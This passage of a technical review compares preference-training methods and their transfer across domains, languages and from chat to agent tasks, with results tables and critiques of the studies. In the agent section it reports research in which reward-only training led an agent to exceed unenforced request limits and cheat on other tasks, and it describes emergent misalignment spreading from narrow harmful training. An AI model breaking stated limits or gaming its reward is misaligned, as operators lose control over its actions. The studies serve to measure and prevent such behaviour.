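A_i is the *advantage* of output i, r_i is its reward, G is the size of the group, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four summaries of the post about the flatmate receive rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the first summary more likely and the last one less likely. GRPO also uses the usual KL penalty and a clipping rule that removes the incentive to move a token's probability ratio beyond a set range in one update. Although GRPO works on groups, it does not use ranking feedback in this reference's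 sense, because the reward model that scores the outputs was trained on pairs.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

The table gives win rates in per cent for models trained only on data from the source domain, Reddit. All of them had SFT on Reddit summaries, and all except those in the SFT row were then trained on Reddit preferences.

| Method | Llama: Reddit | Llama: news | Llama: gap | OLMo: Reddit | OLMo: news | OLMo: gap |
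|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | 41.78 | 39.14 | 2.64 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | 43.09 | 39.04 | 4.05 |
| DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 40.74 | 41.70 | −0.96 |
| KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 | 40.88 | 39.64 | 1.24 |
| ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 | 67.27 | 54.00 | 13.27 |
| PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | 48.21 | 41.70 | 6.51 |
| GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 51.10 | 42.80 | 8.30 |

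Karouzos and colleagues base their case against offline methods on the Llama results. DPO's generalisation gap there is about eight times GRPO's, and they interpret this as a sign that DPO memorises patterns specific to Reddit.

But the two gaps differ by 28.0 points, and 27.3 of those points come from DPO's higher score on Reddit. On news, DPO trails GRPO by 0.7 points, which is too small a difference to justify choosing GRPO for news summaries. Someone who wanted both kinds of summary would choose DPO. The paper's conclusion that offline methods "fail to transfer without explicit target-domain adaptation" is too strong, because DPO on Reddit preferences raised the win rate on news from 36.07% to 58.09% with no news data in either stage of fine-tuning.

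The share of a method's Reddit gain that it retains on news depends on which model the gain is measured from. Measured from the pretrained model, DPO gained 44.90 points on Reddit and 42.13 on news, a ratio of 0.94. Measured from the SFT model, which isolates the preference step, it gained 30.30 and 22.02, a ratio of 0.73, so about a quarter of what DPO added on Reddit did not carry over to news. GRPO's ratios are 2.43 and 7.57, but the second is unstable because GRPO gained only 3.00 points over the SFT model on Reddit.

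DPO looks worse without the SFT stage. It scored 85.17% on Reddit and 38.29% on news, barely above the news score of SFT alone, and its gain retained, measured from the pretrained model, was 0.56. This is the study's best evidence for over-specialisation, but it comes from skipping a stage of the usual pipeline. KTO also did worse on news without SFT (41.00%, with a gap of 38.00). The researchers quote that gap alongside the gaps of DPO and ORPO after SFT, although KTO's own gap after SFT was 29.96. ORPO did better on news without a separate SFT stage (47.60%) than with one (35.30%). ORPO already includes SFT, so it is designed to be used without the extra stage.

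The pattern does not hold for OLMo. Source-only DPO and KTO barely changed its scores in either domain, so their small gaps reflect a failure to learn rather than good transfer. ORPO, an offline method, had the highest news score, more than 11 points above GRPO.

DPO did have a large effect on OLMo when SFT used a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, while the preferences still came only from Reddit. The next table shows how many points each preference method added to the SFT model in this setting.

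| OLMo after mixed SFT | Added on Reddit | Added on news | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.28 | 26.50 | 0.57 |
| KTO | 35.85 | 21.66 | 0.60 |
| ORPO | 23.57 | 16.20 | 0.69 |
| PPO | 4.78 | 2.52 | 0.53 |
| GRPO | 30.95 | 15.47 | 0.50 |

Here GRPO improved a great deal on Reddit, and its gap rose to 16.58 points. It kept a smaller share of its gain than any of the three offline methods. Its gap on Llama may therefore be small largely because it improved so little on Reddit there.

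The training settings support the same conclusion. DPO used a learning rate ten times that of GRPO and PPO, so it could move further from the SFT model in a single pass through the data. The same DPO recipe also changed the Reddit score by +30 points on Llama after Reddit SFT, +2 on Llama after news SFT, −2 on OLMo after Reddit SFT and +51 on OLMo after news SFT. This spread suggests that the interaction between model, starting point and settings determined many of these results. A cleaner test of over-specialisation would stop training with each method at the same Reddit score and then compare the news scores.

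### PPO's higher score on news

On Llama, PPO scored 15 points higher on news than on Reddit, although its reward model was trained only on Reddit comparisons. PPO training raised the news score by 23.62 points, but it also lowered the Reddit win rate from the SFT model's 59.57% to 44.30%, slightly below the pretrained model, so the higher score on news is not a sign of exceptional generalisation.

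Karouzos and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to PPO's known instability, which makes the model forget the source domain. The other runs fit that explanation. When PPO began from the mixed SFT model, both scores barely moved, to 62.50% and 58.10%. When it began from the model trained with SFT on news, the Reddit score fell by 21 points. OLMo showed no such fall. Kirk and colleagues, using the earlier LLaMA 7B, found that PPO outperformed SFT on both Reddit and news.

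*Investigating on RLHF methodology* (Kutalev and Markoff, 2024) describes one way such a decline can happen with PPO. Kutalev and Markoff found that training often diverged suddenly when they normalised the rewards. Normalising the advantages within each batch worked much better, but once the reward stopped rising, the updates stayed as large as before and became chaotic, so the model slowly deteriorated. They had to stop training early or lower the learning rate. Karouzos and colleagues evaluated the final checkpoint of each run, and an earlier PPO checkpoint might have kept more of its Reddit score. This kind of deterioration would explain the loss on Reddit, though not the gain on news.

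Length could explain part of the news gain. In OpenAI's 2020 experiment, longer news summaries received higher ratings. A model that started writing longer summaries could therefore gain on news while losing on Reddit, where the judge's instruction to value precision and concision may matter more. A comparison at equal length could test this conjecture.

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on the same shift, using GPT-4 as the judge. On Reddit, DPO beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%. On news, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%. DPO therefore scored higher on news and lost less in the shift, whereas on Llama-3.1-8B it lost more than PPO. The two studies used different models and different implementations of PPO, and their results don't show which method loses less in general.

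### From engineering questions to cooking questions

The researchers found small gaps for every method when they moved from engineers' questions to cooks' questions, and they call helpfulness "largely invariant to domain shift". With source-only training, Llama's win rates on cooking questions ranged from 58.05% (PPO) to 62.00% (GRPO).

The pretrained Llama model, however, already had a win rate of 61.37% on cooking, and none of the six methods improved on that by more than 0.63 points. SFT raised the score on engineering questions from 54.59% to 60.74%, but DPO and KTO then added at most 0.3 points, and ORPO, PPO and GRPO lost about six points. Preference training hardly improved performance on the source domain, so the experiment could not show whether such a gain carries over to another domain.

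SFT on engineers' answers raised OLMo's cooking score from 57.34% to 64.35%. Each of the five preference methods then lowered it by 5.8 to 16.3 points, and ORPO left it well below the pretrained model's score. Most of these runs still look like successful transfer when judged by the gap alone.

The judge may also have missed a difference in style. Karouzos and colleagues noticed that models trained on AskEngineers tended to treat cooking as a physics problem. One user asked whether the chopped celery, carrots and onions under a roasting turkey flavour the bird or stop the dripping fat from smoking. The DPO model explained how vegetables soak up fat, prevent smoke and flare-ups, and protect the underside of the meat. The judge counted such answers as helpful. A physical explanation was reasonable in this case, though, because the user had asked about smoke.

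The researchers measured the effect by giving the judge new instructions that penalise answers written in the wrong field's style. The table shows Llama's win rates on cooking questions under the original and new instructions.

| Training | Standard judge | Domain-aware judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on engineering | 60.08 | 57.06 | −3.02 |
| SFT on both | 60.68 | 60.24 | −0.44 |
| SFT on cooking | 64.94 | 61.45 | −3.49 |
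| SFT on engineering, then DPO | 61.45 | 57.62 | −3.83 |
| SFT on both, then DPO | 58.80 | 60.94 | +2.14 |
| SFT on cooking, then DPO | 64.69 | 61.92 | −2.77 |

Models trained only on engineering lost three to four points, which the researchers take as proof that the standard judge had hidden part of the gap. But the model with SFT on cooks' own answers lost 3.49 points, more than its engineering counterpart, and an engineering style cannot explain that loss. The new instructions may have made the judge favour the human reference answers more, which come from the cooking forum. The domain-aware scores suggest that the standard judge's scores shift easily by a few points, which is as large as most of the gaps on this task.

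For each forum, three volunteer annotators checked the standard judge on 60 pairs. Excluding ties, the judge agreed with individual annotators 62% to 80% of the time, and annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. The judge therefore agreed with annotators about as often as they agreed with one another, but their own agreement was weak. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.25 and 0.30 between annotators. The annotators needed no expertise in either field, so they could not be relied on to catch an answer that a professional cook would find odd. The check did not cover summaries, the task with the largest gaps.

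### From cybercrime to violence

The two pretrained models often complied with harmful requests. Llama's safety score was 38.40% on cybercrime and 32.90% on violence, while OLMo's was 35.94% on cybercrime and 48.22% on violence. After SFT on the preferred cybercrime responses, the violence scores were between 39% and 42%, a modest rise for Llama but a fall for OLMo. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that refusal of cybercrime requests does not transfer to violence.

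A small drop between domains can result from a low score in the source domain. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime comparisons scored 43.90% on cybercrime and 39.50% on violence. It had not learned to refuse cybercrime requests reliably, so there was little refusal to transfer. One likely reason is that, with comparison labels, the safer of two outputs earns a higher reward even when both are harmful.

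KTO did much better than DPO, at least on OLMo. Without an SFT stage, KTO scored 74.52% on cybercrime and 76.49% on violence, while DPO scored 55.20% and 58.12%. KTO retained 0.73 of its gain over the pretrained model, and DPO retained 0.51. The researchers suggest that separate good and bad labels may suit the task better than pairs. KTO is an offline method, yet it gave the highest safety score on the target domain among the OLMo models that had no help from a stronger model. This does not fit a general rule that online training transfers better.

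The moderation score measures only the absence of flagged content, so a model that refused every request or answered with gibberish would score 100%. Finding out whether safer models had become less useful would require a second test, on harmless questions that mention weapons or hacking.

### Mixing target-domain examples into SFT

Karouzos and colleagues found that the choice of data often mattered more than the choice of method. The easiest change is to include example outputs from the target domain in the SFT stage and keep the preference data unchanged. On Llama, SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries scored 57.31% on news, compared with 36.07% for SFT on Reddit alone. The higher score is about what DPO or GRPO reached with source-only training.

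DPO, an offline method, raised the news score to 68.50% on Llama and 66.90% on OLMo when applied to Reddit preferences after mixed SFT. These are the highest news scores for either model without a teacher model. On Llama, GRPO added 3.4 points to the mixed SFT score, PPO added less than one, and KTO and ORPO lowered it slightly. The gaps for DPO are large, at 19.22 points on Llama and 20.88 on OLMo, and the researchers cite the OLMo gap as a case of amplified specialisation in the source domain. Yet OLMo's news score is 25 points higher with this training than with source-only DPO, which has a slightly negative gap.

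The order of the SFT stages also mattered. Llama scored 56.40% on news when trained on news first and Reddit second, but 35.22% in the reverse order. Ordinary forgetting would produce the opposite result, since models usually do best on the data they have seen last. The researchers suggest that early training on news gives the model a stable foundation of style, while late training on news damages the summarising skill it acquired from Reddit. However, SFT on news alone scored 54.90%, so this explanation works only if the Reddit stage somehow made later training on news harmful. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell a real effect of order from an unlucky run.

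Llama scored 56.82% on news when it was trained with SFT on news and then DPO on Reddit preferences. Adding SFT on Reddit between the two stages raised the news score to 65.56% and the Reddit score from 67.83% to 91.88%. DPO seems to work better when the starting model already writes outputs like those in the preference pairs.

### Pseudo-labelling with a stronger model

The most effective strategy for summaries was pseudo-labelling, in which a stronger model supplies the preference data that the target domain lacks. The stronger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three summaries of each news article, and the researchers paired each one, as the preferred output, with the original reference summary, as the rejected output. They assumed that Llama's summary was better, without having a person or model compare the two. They then tested this assumption on 200 pairs, and GPT-5-nano preferred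 Llama's text in 96.5% of the news pairs and 97.5% of the cooking pairs.

With the full set of this data, SFT brought Llama's news score to 83.37%, the highest of the six methods. DPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO scored between 78.50% and 83.01%, and PPO reached 61.42%. The gain came from imitating the teacher, a better writer, in the target domain. SFT uses only the teacher's summaries and ignores the comparisons, so on Llama the preferences added nothing. On OLMo, DPO scored 72.26%, less than two points above SFT's 70.54%.

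The test also favours this strategy, because the pseudo-labelled data rewards outputs that the judge, GPT-5-nano, prefers to the reference. In 2020, human labellers rated these same news references below the articles' own opening sentences, so a high win rate against them does not show that news readers would like the outputs.

Karouzos and colleagues had the same teacher write summaries of Reddit posts, then trained Llama on those summaries to find out whether the teacher's quality or the domain of the data had made the difference.

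| Training data | SFT: Reddit | SFT: news | DPO: Reddit | DPO: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 59.57 | 36.07 | 89.87 | 58.09 |
| Teacher's Reddit data | 72.41 | 44.15 | 90.52 | 62.88 |
| Teacher's news data | 95.70 | 83.37 | 95.79 | 78.50 |

On news, the teacher's Reddit data improved SFT by 8.08 points and DPO by 4.79. Switching to the teacher's news data added a further 39.22 points for SFT and 15.62 for DPO. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from domain relevance.

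The scores on Reddit complicate this conclusion. SFT on the teacher's news summaries won 95.70% of comparisons on Reddit posts, while SFT on the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts won only 72.41%. If relevance to the domain were the main cause, training on the Reddit data should have worked better on Reddit. Something else about the news data must have helped in both domains. News articles average 760 tokens and Reddit posts 310, and the teacher's summaries of news articles may also have been longer or more detailed. The gap between the two training sets on Reddit is smaller for DPO, at 5 points compared with 23 for SFT.

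The model trained on pseudo-labelled news scored higher on Reddit, its unfamiliar domain, than on news. Llama before any fine-tuning also scored higher on Reddit, by 29 points. The Reddit test is therefore probably easier for Llama to win, and part of every Llama gap in the study may come from a difference between the tests rather than from the change of domain.

Using only a tenth of the synthetic data made little difference, changing the news scores by between −1.42 points (DPO) and +1.37 (KTO). The larger size of the news set therefore does not explain its advantage. However, a tenth of 287,000 articles is still almost 29,000, so the result does not show that a few hundred examples would be enough.

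In the safety experiment, the researchers instructed the teacher to decline harmful requests and offer safe alternatives. Every method except PPO brought Llama's safety score above 95% on violence and above 99% on cybercrime. GRPO scored 39.50% on violence with a reward model trained on human labels and 95.60% with one trained on the teacher's data. On OLMo, both PPO and DPO fell short. SFT on the teacher's responses scored 95.64% on violence, but a following stage of DPO on the teacher's pairs cut this to 63.14%, which shows that preference training can undo what SFT achieved even when both use the same data from the target domain. KTO and ORPO on the same model stayed above 95%.

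On cooking questions, pseudo-labelling raised Llama's scores from about 60% to between 75% and 77% for SFT and the three offline methods. Scores also rose under the domain-aware judge, from 75.52% to 79.00% for DPO and from 76.04% to 77.60% for SFT.

### One template for every article

Pseudo-labelling made the outputs much more alike. The researchers sampled 16 summaries from every Llama model for each of 500 prompts and measured their variety with the three metrics Kirk and colleagues used. The figures below show how much summaries of the same news article differ in meaning, with higher numbers meaning more variety.

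| SFT data | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Reddit and news | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Teacher's news data | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

In the bottom row, the preference data also came from the teacher. SFT on the teacher's text alone reduced variety to 0.07, so preference training did not cause the collapse. PPO and GRPO kept about three times as much variety as the offline methods in this row. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to training on the model's own samples, with a KL penalty to keep it near the reference model. But the reference model had also been through SFT on the teacher's data, so the penalty alone can't explain the extra variety.

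The first row does not support the researchers' more general claim that online training preserves diversity. With source-only training, PPO produced the least variety of all six methods, and KTO, an offline method, kept more than GRPO.

These numbers do not measure how similar a model's summaries are across articles. The researchers separately compared summaries of three news stories, about food trends, tourism on a Greek island and video technology in football. For all three, the DPO model trained on pseudo-labels opened with "The article discusses", went on to what the author argues or advises, and closed with a further point from the article. The DPO model trained on Reddit preferences began its football summary with Frank Lampard's disallowed goal in 2010. Its win rate on news was 20 points lower, since the judge evaluates one summary at a time and cannot detect a structure repeated across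 summaries.

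## Do the gains reach other languages, and do they carry from chat to agent tasks?

Training a model on feedback in one language usually improves its outputs in others, although the gains are less certain for languages with little training data. There is less evidence on agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. This evidence comes from models trained with rewards that a program computes, and it shows both useful skills and rule-breaking spreading to new tasks.

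### A reward model from another language

Suppose a developer wants better Spanish summaries but has human judgements only of English ones. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested training a reward model on the English judgements and using it to score the Spanish summaries. The scores can then guide PPO or best-of-N as a Spanish reward model's would. The method assumes that a good summary remains good in translation, and it requires a base model that has learned both languages.

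The summarisation experiments covered every combination of German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. People rated single summaries as good or bad, so the labels are not preference feedback as this reference defines it. For open-ended dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian, the reward models learned from human choices between replies, which do count as preference feedback. PPO did not work well on the dialogue data, so the researchers focused on best-of-N.

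Self-described native or advanced speakers compared the results with outputs from an SFT model in the same language. They judged only English and Spanish. The table gives the win rates for summaries as percentages, where 50 means no improvement.

| Language of the reward model | English, best-of-N | English, PPO | Spanish, best-of-N | Spanish, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.0 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
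| English | 60.9 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 65.9 |
| Spanish | 62.6 | 58.7 | 69.0 | 62.7 |
| Russian | 51.9 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 60.6 |
| Turkish | 61.8 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 64.9 |
| Vietnamese | 52.3 | 66.2 | 61.2 | 64.7 |

All 20 combinations with a reward model from another language scored above 50%. In dialogue, the Spanish reward model won a larger share of comparisons than the English one on both English replies (71.4% vs. 67.6%) and Spanish replies (56.4% vs. 52.0%).

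Each PPO figure is based on 250 comparisons and each best-of-N figure on 100, so the margins of error are about 6 and 10 points. Most differences between rows could therefore be chance. The finding that most combinations improved is more reliable, because evaluations by two language models, GPT-4 and PaLM-2-L, also showed it.

The SFT model still needs suitable data in the target language. When it was trained on real Turkish summaries, best-of-64 selection by the English reward model won 67.2% of comparisons, with PaLM-2-L as the judge. When it was trained on English data translated into Turkish, the win rate fell to 47.1%. Translation errors explain only part of the loss, since Turkish data translated into English and back gave 61.7%. The rest probably came from the change of domain, because the English and Turkish datasets contained different kinds of text.

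### Why a foreign reward model sometimes works better

Wu and colleagues suggest that using a reward model trained in another language protects against over-optimisation, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its reward model. A Spanish reward model might overrate summaries with certain Spanish words, and a model writing in Spanish can learn to use those words. An English reward model may similarly overrate summaries with certain English words, but a model writing in Spanish will rarely produce them.

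They offer three pieces of evidence, all weak. First, reward models from another language came out ahead less often when the judge was the target-language reward model than when it was a general language model. But the same-language systems had optimised exactly that score, so they would do well on it under any explanation. Second, translating the labels and training a new reward model in the target language gave an average win rate of 57.5%, against 58.8% from using the original reward model directly. As the researchers acknowledge, poor translation could also explain this gap. Third, word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores when it judged its own language and 63% when it judged another, a very small difference.

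The amount of feedback explains some cases more simply. The English dialogue reward model learned from 22,076 comparisons and the Russian one from 2,627. On Russian test pairs, the English model agreed with people 76.3% of the time and the Russian model 64.4%. The Russian model did worse than a rule based only on length (71.1%). The English model also chose better Russian replies, which is unsurprising given how few Russian comparisons there were.

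The Vietnamese reward model is harder to explain, because it had the highest PPO score on English summaries but was only slightly more accurate on Vietnamese summaries than always guessing the more common label. Across the summarisation experiments, a reward model's accuracy in a language hardly predicted how useful it was for training in that language, and neither the similarity between the languages nor their share of the pretraining data predicted it. A developer choosing a source language therefore has little evidence to use beyond results in other languages. English was usually a good choice, and it was the best source for all six languages under best-of-64, as judged by PaLM-2-L.

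### Preferences in English, answers in other languages

*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) also reports that reward models trained on English preferences scored higher on average than those trained on preferences in the target language, as measured on a multilingual version of the RewardBench test. Newer methods use English preferences to create training data in other languages.

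Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, do this without a separate reward model. They start from a version of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on English preferences from an AI judge. The model writes ten answers to each prompt in Spanish, Russian, German and French, and its own implicit reward scores them:

$$R(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid P + x_{\mathrm{en}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid P + x_{\mathrm{en}})} - \alpha|y|$$

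Here x_en is the English version of the prompt, P is an instruction to answer in the target language, |y| is the answer's length and α sets the length penalty. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a new preference pair for another round of DPO. Only the answer is in another language, so the prompt stays close to the English data from which the model learned its preferences.

The researchers compared this score with three alternatives, using GPT-4o's choices on 100 pairs per language as the standard. The averages below cover the four non-English languages.

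| How the answer was scored | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| English prompt, original answer | 65% |
| Prompt and answer both in the target language | 56% |
| English prompt, answer translated into English | 47% |
| Separate reward model trained on multilingual human votes | 62% |

Translating the answers made the scores no better than guessing, and Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorts the text. The 3-point lead over the separate reward model could be chance. After two rounds of training, the average win rate across the training languages improved by 12.72%, but by only 5.97% after correcting for length, because much of the apparent gain came from longer answers.

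*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) uses a separate reward model, trained on English preferences but built on the multilingual Qwen3-8B. The model being trained writes 64 answers to each translated prompt, and the reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and the answer scoring closest to two standard deviations below the average becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains the model on these pairs. The scores need not be comparable between languages, because each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt.

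After training on data in Danish, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, EuroLLM-9B beat its starting version on open-ended prompts in all seven languages. Its length-corrected win rates were 53.8% to 58.4% with a Qwen model as the judge. A smaller model, aya-3B, reached 55.5% to 66.3%. A second judge, Magistral, gave aya-3B only 47.4% to 54.9%, with Danish and English below 50%. Zhang and colleagues point out that Magistral is a less accurate judge in other languages. But the Qwen judge may share some preferences with the reward model, which is based on an earlier Qwen model, and the study includes no human evaluation to show which judge is more accurate.

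Scores on tests of reading, knowledge and reasoning barely moved. Zhang and colleagues write that DPO improved aya-3B in 11 of 14 settings, but their table shows improvements in only 7, none larger than 0.6 points. DPO's clearest benefit was that it avoided the losses SFT caused. SFT on translated answers lowered EuroLLM-9B's scores in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the training data, by 5 to 8 points, while DPO raised them by 0.2 to 0.5.

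The researchers also tested transfer from English directly, by training EuroLLM-9B with DPO on English answers alone and evaluating it in six other languages. They report that training in the target language worked better in most of them, and treat this as important support for their method. Most of the advantage comes from Italian, where training in the target language raised the score by 3.6 points and training on English lowered it by 0.7. Across the other five languages, training on English added an average of 0.6 points and training in the target language added 0.3. On this evidence, translating the prompts is hardly worth the effort for these tests.

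Training in a new language can also damage the model's English. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) proposes a preference method that uses the model's knowledge of English to guide training in the target language. In most cases, models trained this way scored higher in English than those trained with rival methods, although the training data for all the methods included English.

### Languages with little training data

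Most of the successes above involve European languages that are common on the web. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on widely used languages were often unreliable on low-resource Indian languages. A reward model cannot apply preferences learned from English to a language that its base model can barely process, so the base model limits what the feedback can do.

The CroCo method nevertheless improved EuroLLM-9B's open-ended answers in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. EuroLLM's developers designed it for European languages, and all four use the Latin alphabet, so these results are weak evidence about Telugu or Swahili. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports accuracy gains in Korean, Thai and Chinese from reward models trained to ignore differences between domains, but the best accuracy in these languages was only 62% to 68%.

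According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a method based on the reward gap between safe and unsafe answers outperformed ordinary RLHF and DPO on safety tests across languages. The review also describes an attempt to teach student models to refuse by imitating a stronger model. Training on unfiltered data made the students up to 16.6 percentage points easier to misuse because some of the stronger model's refusals were ambiguous. Removing the ambiguous refusals reduced the damage.

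In these studies it is difficult to tell whether a weak result comes from the reward model or from the model it trains. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, avoid this problem by using a program to check whether each answer is correct (a verifiable reward), so the reward is equally accurate in every language. They used GRPO to train nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on reasoning puzzles in one of 11 languages at a time, and tested each trained model in all 11 languages. The table shows the average improvement, in percentage points, on new examples of the training puzzles when the reward also favoured reasoning in English.

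| Test language | Trained in English | Trained in the test language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| German | 22.9 | 26.4 |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 27.5 |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 |

Training in English produced 87% of the gain in German that training in German would have produced. For Swahili, the share was 54%. Some languages therefore benefit much less than others from training in English, even when the reward has no errors. With preference feedback, any errors in the reward model would add to this loss.

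Some severe losses also don't show in the averages. Training Qwen3-4B slightly raised its score on easy mathematics but lowered its score on hard mathematics by 15.7 points in the training language and 20.7 points in others. Training on English prompts mostly prevented this decline. Training the already post-trained Qwen3 models on only Swahili or Telugu prompts also caused large losses on new tasks with English content, though performance in the training language held up. A developer who tested only the language and puzzles used in training would have missed all of these losses. Dobler and colleagues did not use a KL penalty, which might have limited the losses, and they ran each configuration only once.

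### From answering to acting

A judge can read a chat model's answer in full. An agent may search files, run programs and send requests before it delivers anything, and a good final result does not show whether it broke a rule along the way. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on such tasks and found that the training method can make these violations more common.

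In one task, the agent must complete as many computing jobs as it can, using its own machine and an external service. The instructions limit the number of external requests, but the software does not enforce the limit, and the agent can finish more jobs by exceeding it. Shen made sure the agent could always complete the basic task within the rules, but some violation would earn a higher reward than any rule-following strategy. A program measured the work and checked the record of actions, without human preferences or an AI judge.

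Shen trained one model on the reward for work alone. A second model received the same reward with a penalty:

$$R(\tau) = R_{\mathrm{task}}(\tau) - \lambda I(\tau)$$

Here τ is the full sequence of actions, and I(τ) is 1 if any action broke a rule and 0 otherwise. The weight λ must be greater than the difference in reward between the best violation and the best honest run. If the best honest run gets 0.7 and the best violation gets 1.0, a penalty of 0.2 reduces the violation's reward to 0.8, which is still higher than the honest run's. A penalty of 0.4 reduces it to 0.6, which makes honesty the better strategy. Shen used a penalty of 1.

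| | Before training | Trained on work alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations that earned more than any honest run | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Tasks completed without breaking a rule | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the limit (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with wider permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The model trained on work alone became more capable, as its performance with wider permission shows, but also much more likely to break the limit. The penalised model became more capable and less likely to break the limit. It still used the extra requests when the instructions allowed them, so it had not simply learned to avoid the external service.

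Even when only a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict between reward and rules, the share of attempts with a profitable violation reached 97.9% after 128 updates.

### Violations and protection on new tasks

Violations also became more common outside the training tasks. After training on work alone, the agent exceeded its limits more often in a workshop scenario that had the same underlying rules but different documents, tools and vocabulary. On 25 tasks from an outside collection, the share of runs flagged for cheating rose from 32% to 68% after training on a different task. Shen chose these tasks as illustrations, so the figures do not estimate how common such behaviour is in general.

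Protection against violations also carried over when Shen trained agents on resource limits and tested them on release workflows, in which an agent must supply valid evidence and approval before publishing its work. In these tests, the requirements change after the agent has begun. For instance, the owner might introduce a new validation rule when the agent already has a passing report. The agent trained on work alone completed 53.1% of these tasks without a violation, and the penalised agent completed 89.1%. Both did all the required work. On a harder version, in which the approval creates new obligations, the figures were 27.1% and 62.5%.

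These comparisons are with an agent whose training had encouraged violations, so they do not separate restraint learned from the penalty from restraint the model already had. Tests with newly worded limits are more convincing, because the penalised agent also committed fewer profitable violations than the untrained model. The protection was incomplete. An agent that had learned to follow rules about test reports still committed profitable violations in 27.4% of attempts at a resource-allocation task, compared with 45.2% for the agent trained on work alone.

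The effect of preference feedback depends largely on what the annotator can see. An annotator who sees only the two finished batches of work will probably prefer the larger one, and a reward model trained on that choice would favour the agent that broke the limit. Showing the annotator the record of actions could reverse the preference, though a person may not notice one unauthorised request among hundreds of permitted ones. Shen did not test preference labels or vary the model's earlier chat training, so the results do not show whether feedback on chat answers makes a model more careful as an agent.

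### Shared tasks and shared topics

*Emergent misalignment* is the spread of unwanted behaviour from narrow training to unrelated situations. In the best-known example, a model trained only to write insecure code began to endorse extremist politics. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) investigated where such behaviour spreads. The study used SFT on harmful example answers rather than preference feedback, but its design separates two changes that most tests of transfer combine.

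The researchers crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a model on harmful answers from one of the 12 combinations, such as medical advice, and tested it on all of them. A language model counted an answer as misaligned if it was both harmful and coherent. Harmful behaviour spread more readily to a new topic than to a new task. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a harmful summary of a medical text. However, harmful behaviour spread strongly between advice and tutoring in both directions, perhaps because both can involve telling the user what to do.

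Some tasks, such as summarising a passage about mathematics, leave little room for harm. To rule out this explanation, Askin and colleagues built an artificial language in which the "misaligned" answer was just an alternative to the usual one. They could then vary topic similarity and task similarity separately, and task similarity again mattered more.

Useful skills may follow the same pattern. In experiments by Dobler and colleagues, training on English puzzles improved performance by 22.9 points on the same types of puzzle in German, but by only 9.1 points on new types of puzzle in English. The comparison is rough, because the new puzzles may have offered less room for improvement. Still, it is a reason for caution about whether gains in chat carry over to agent tasks, because moving from chat to tool use changes the task even when the topic and language stay the same.

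Repairing the damage depended much less on the task. Training on good answers from almost any one of the 12 combinations brought misaligned answers close to zero across a broad set of prompts. The tests covered only written answers, not tool use, so they don't show whether ordinary chat training could also correct an agent.

Askin and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, a form of training closer to RLHF. A student model writes its own answers to harmless prompts, and a misaligned teacher model supplies only the probability it would have given to each token. The student still became misaligned, and more so than when it imitated complete answers written by the teacher. Training can therefore be unsafe even with harmless prompts and self-written answers if the model doing the scoring has unwanted tendencies. An AI judge or reward model has a similar role in preference training, but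 it usually gives one score or choice for a whole answer, which carries far less information than a probability for every token. A separate experiment would be needed to test whether unwanted tendencies can spread through such a limited signal.

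## How well do reward models judge unfamiliar prompts and responses?

Reward models typically pick the preferred output in 70% to 80% of comparisons like those in their training data, and less often when the outputs come from another source. Unfamiliar outputs are hard to avoid in RLHF because training changes the model that writes them.

### How training makes the outputs unfamiliar

Suppose developers train a reward model on comparisons between an SFT model's summaries of Reddit posts, then run PPO on the same posts. At first, the policy's summaries resemble those in the comparisons, but eventually it writes summaries that the SFT model would rarely have produced. The reward model then faces a response shift, even though the prompts haven't changed.

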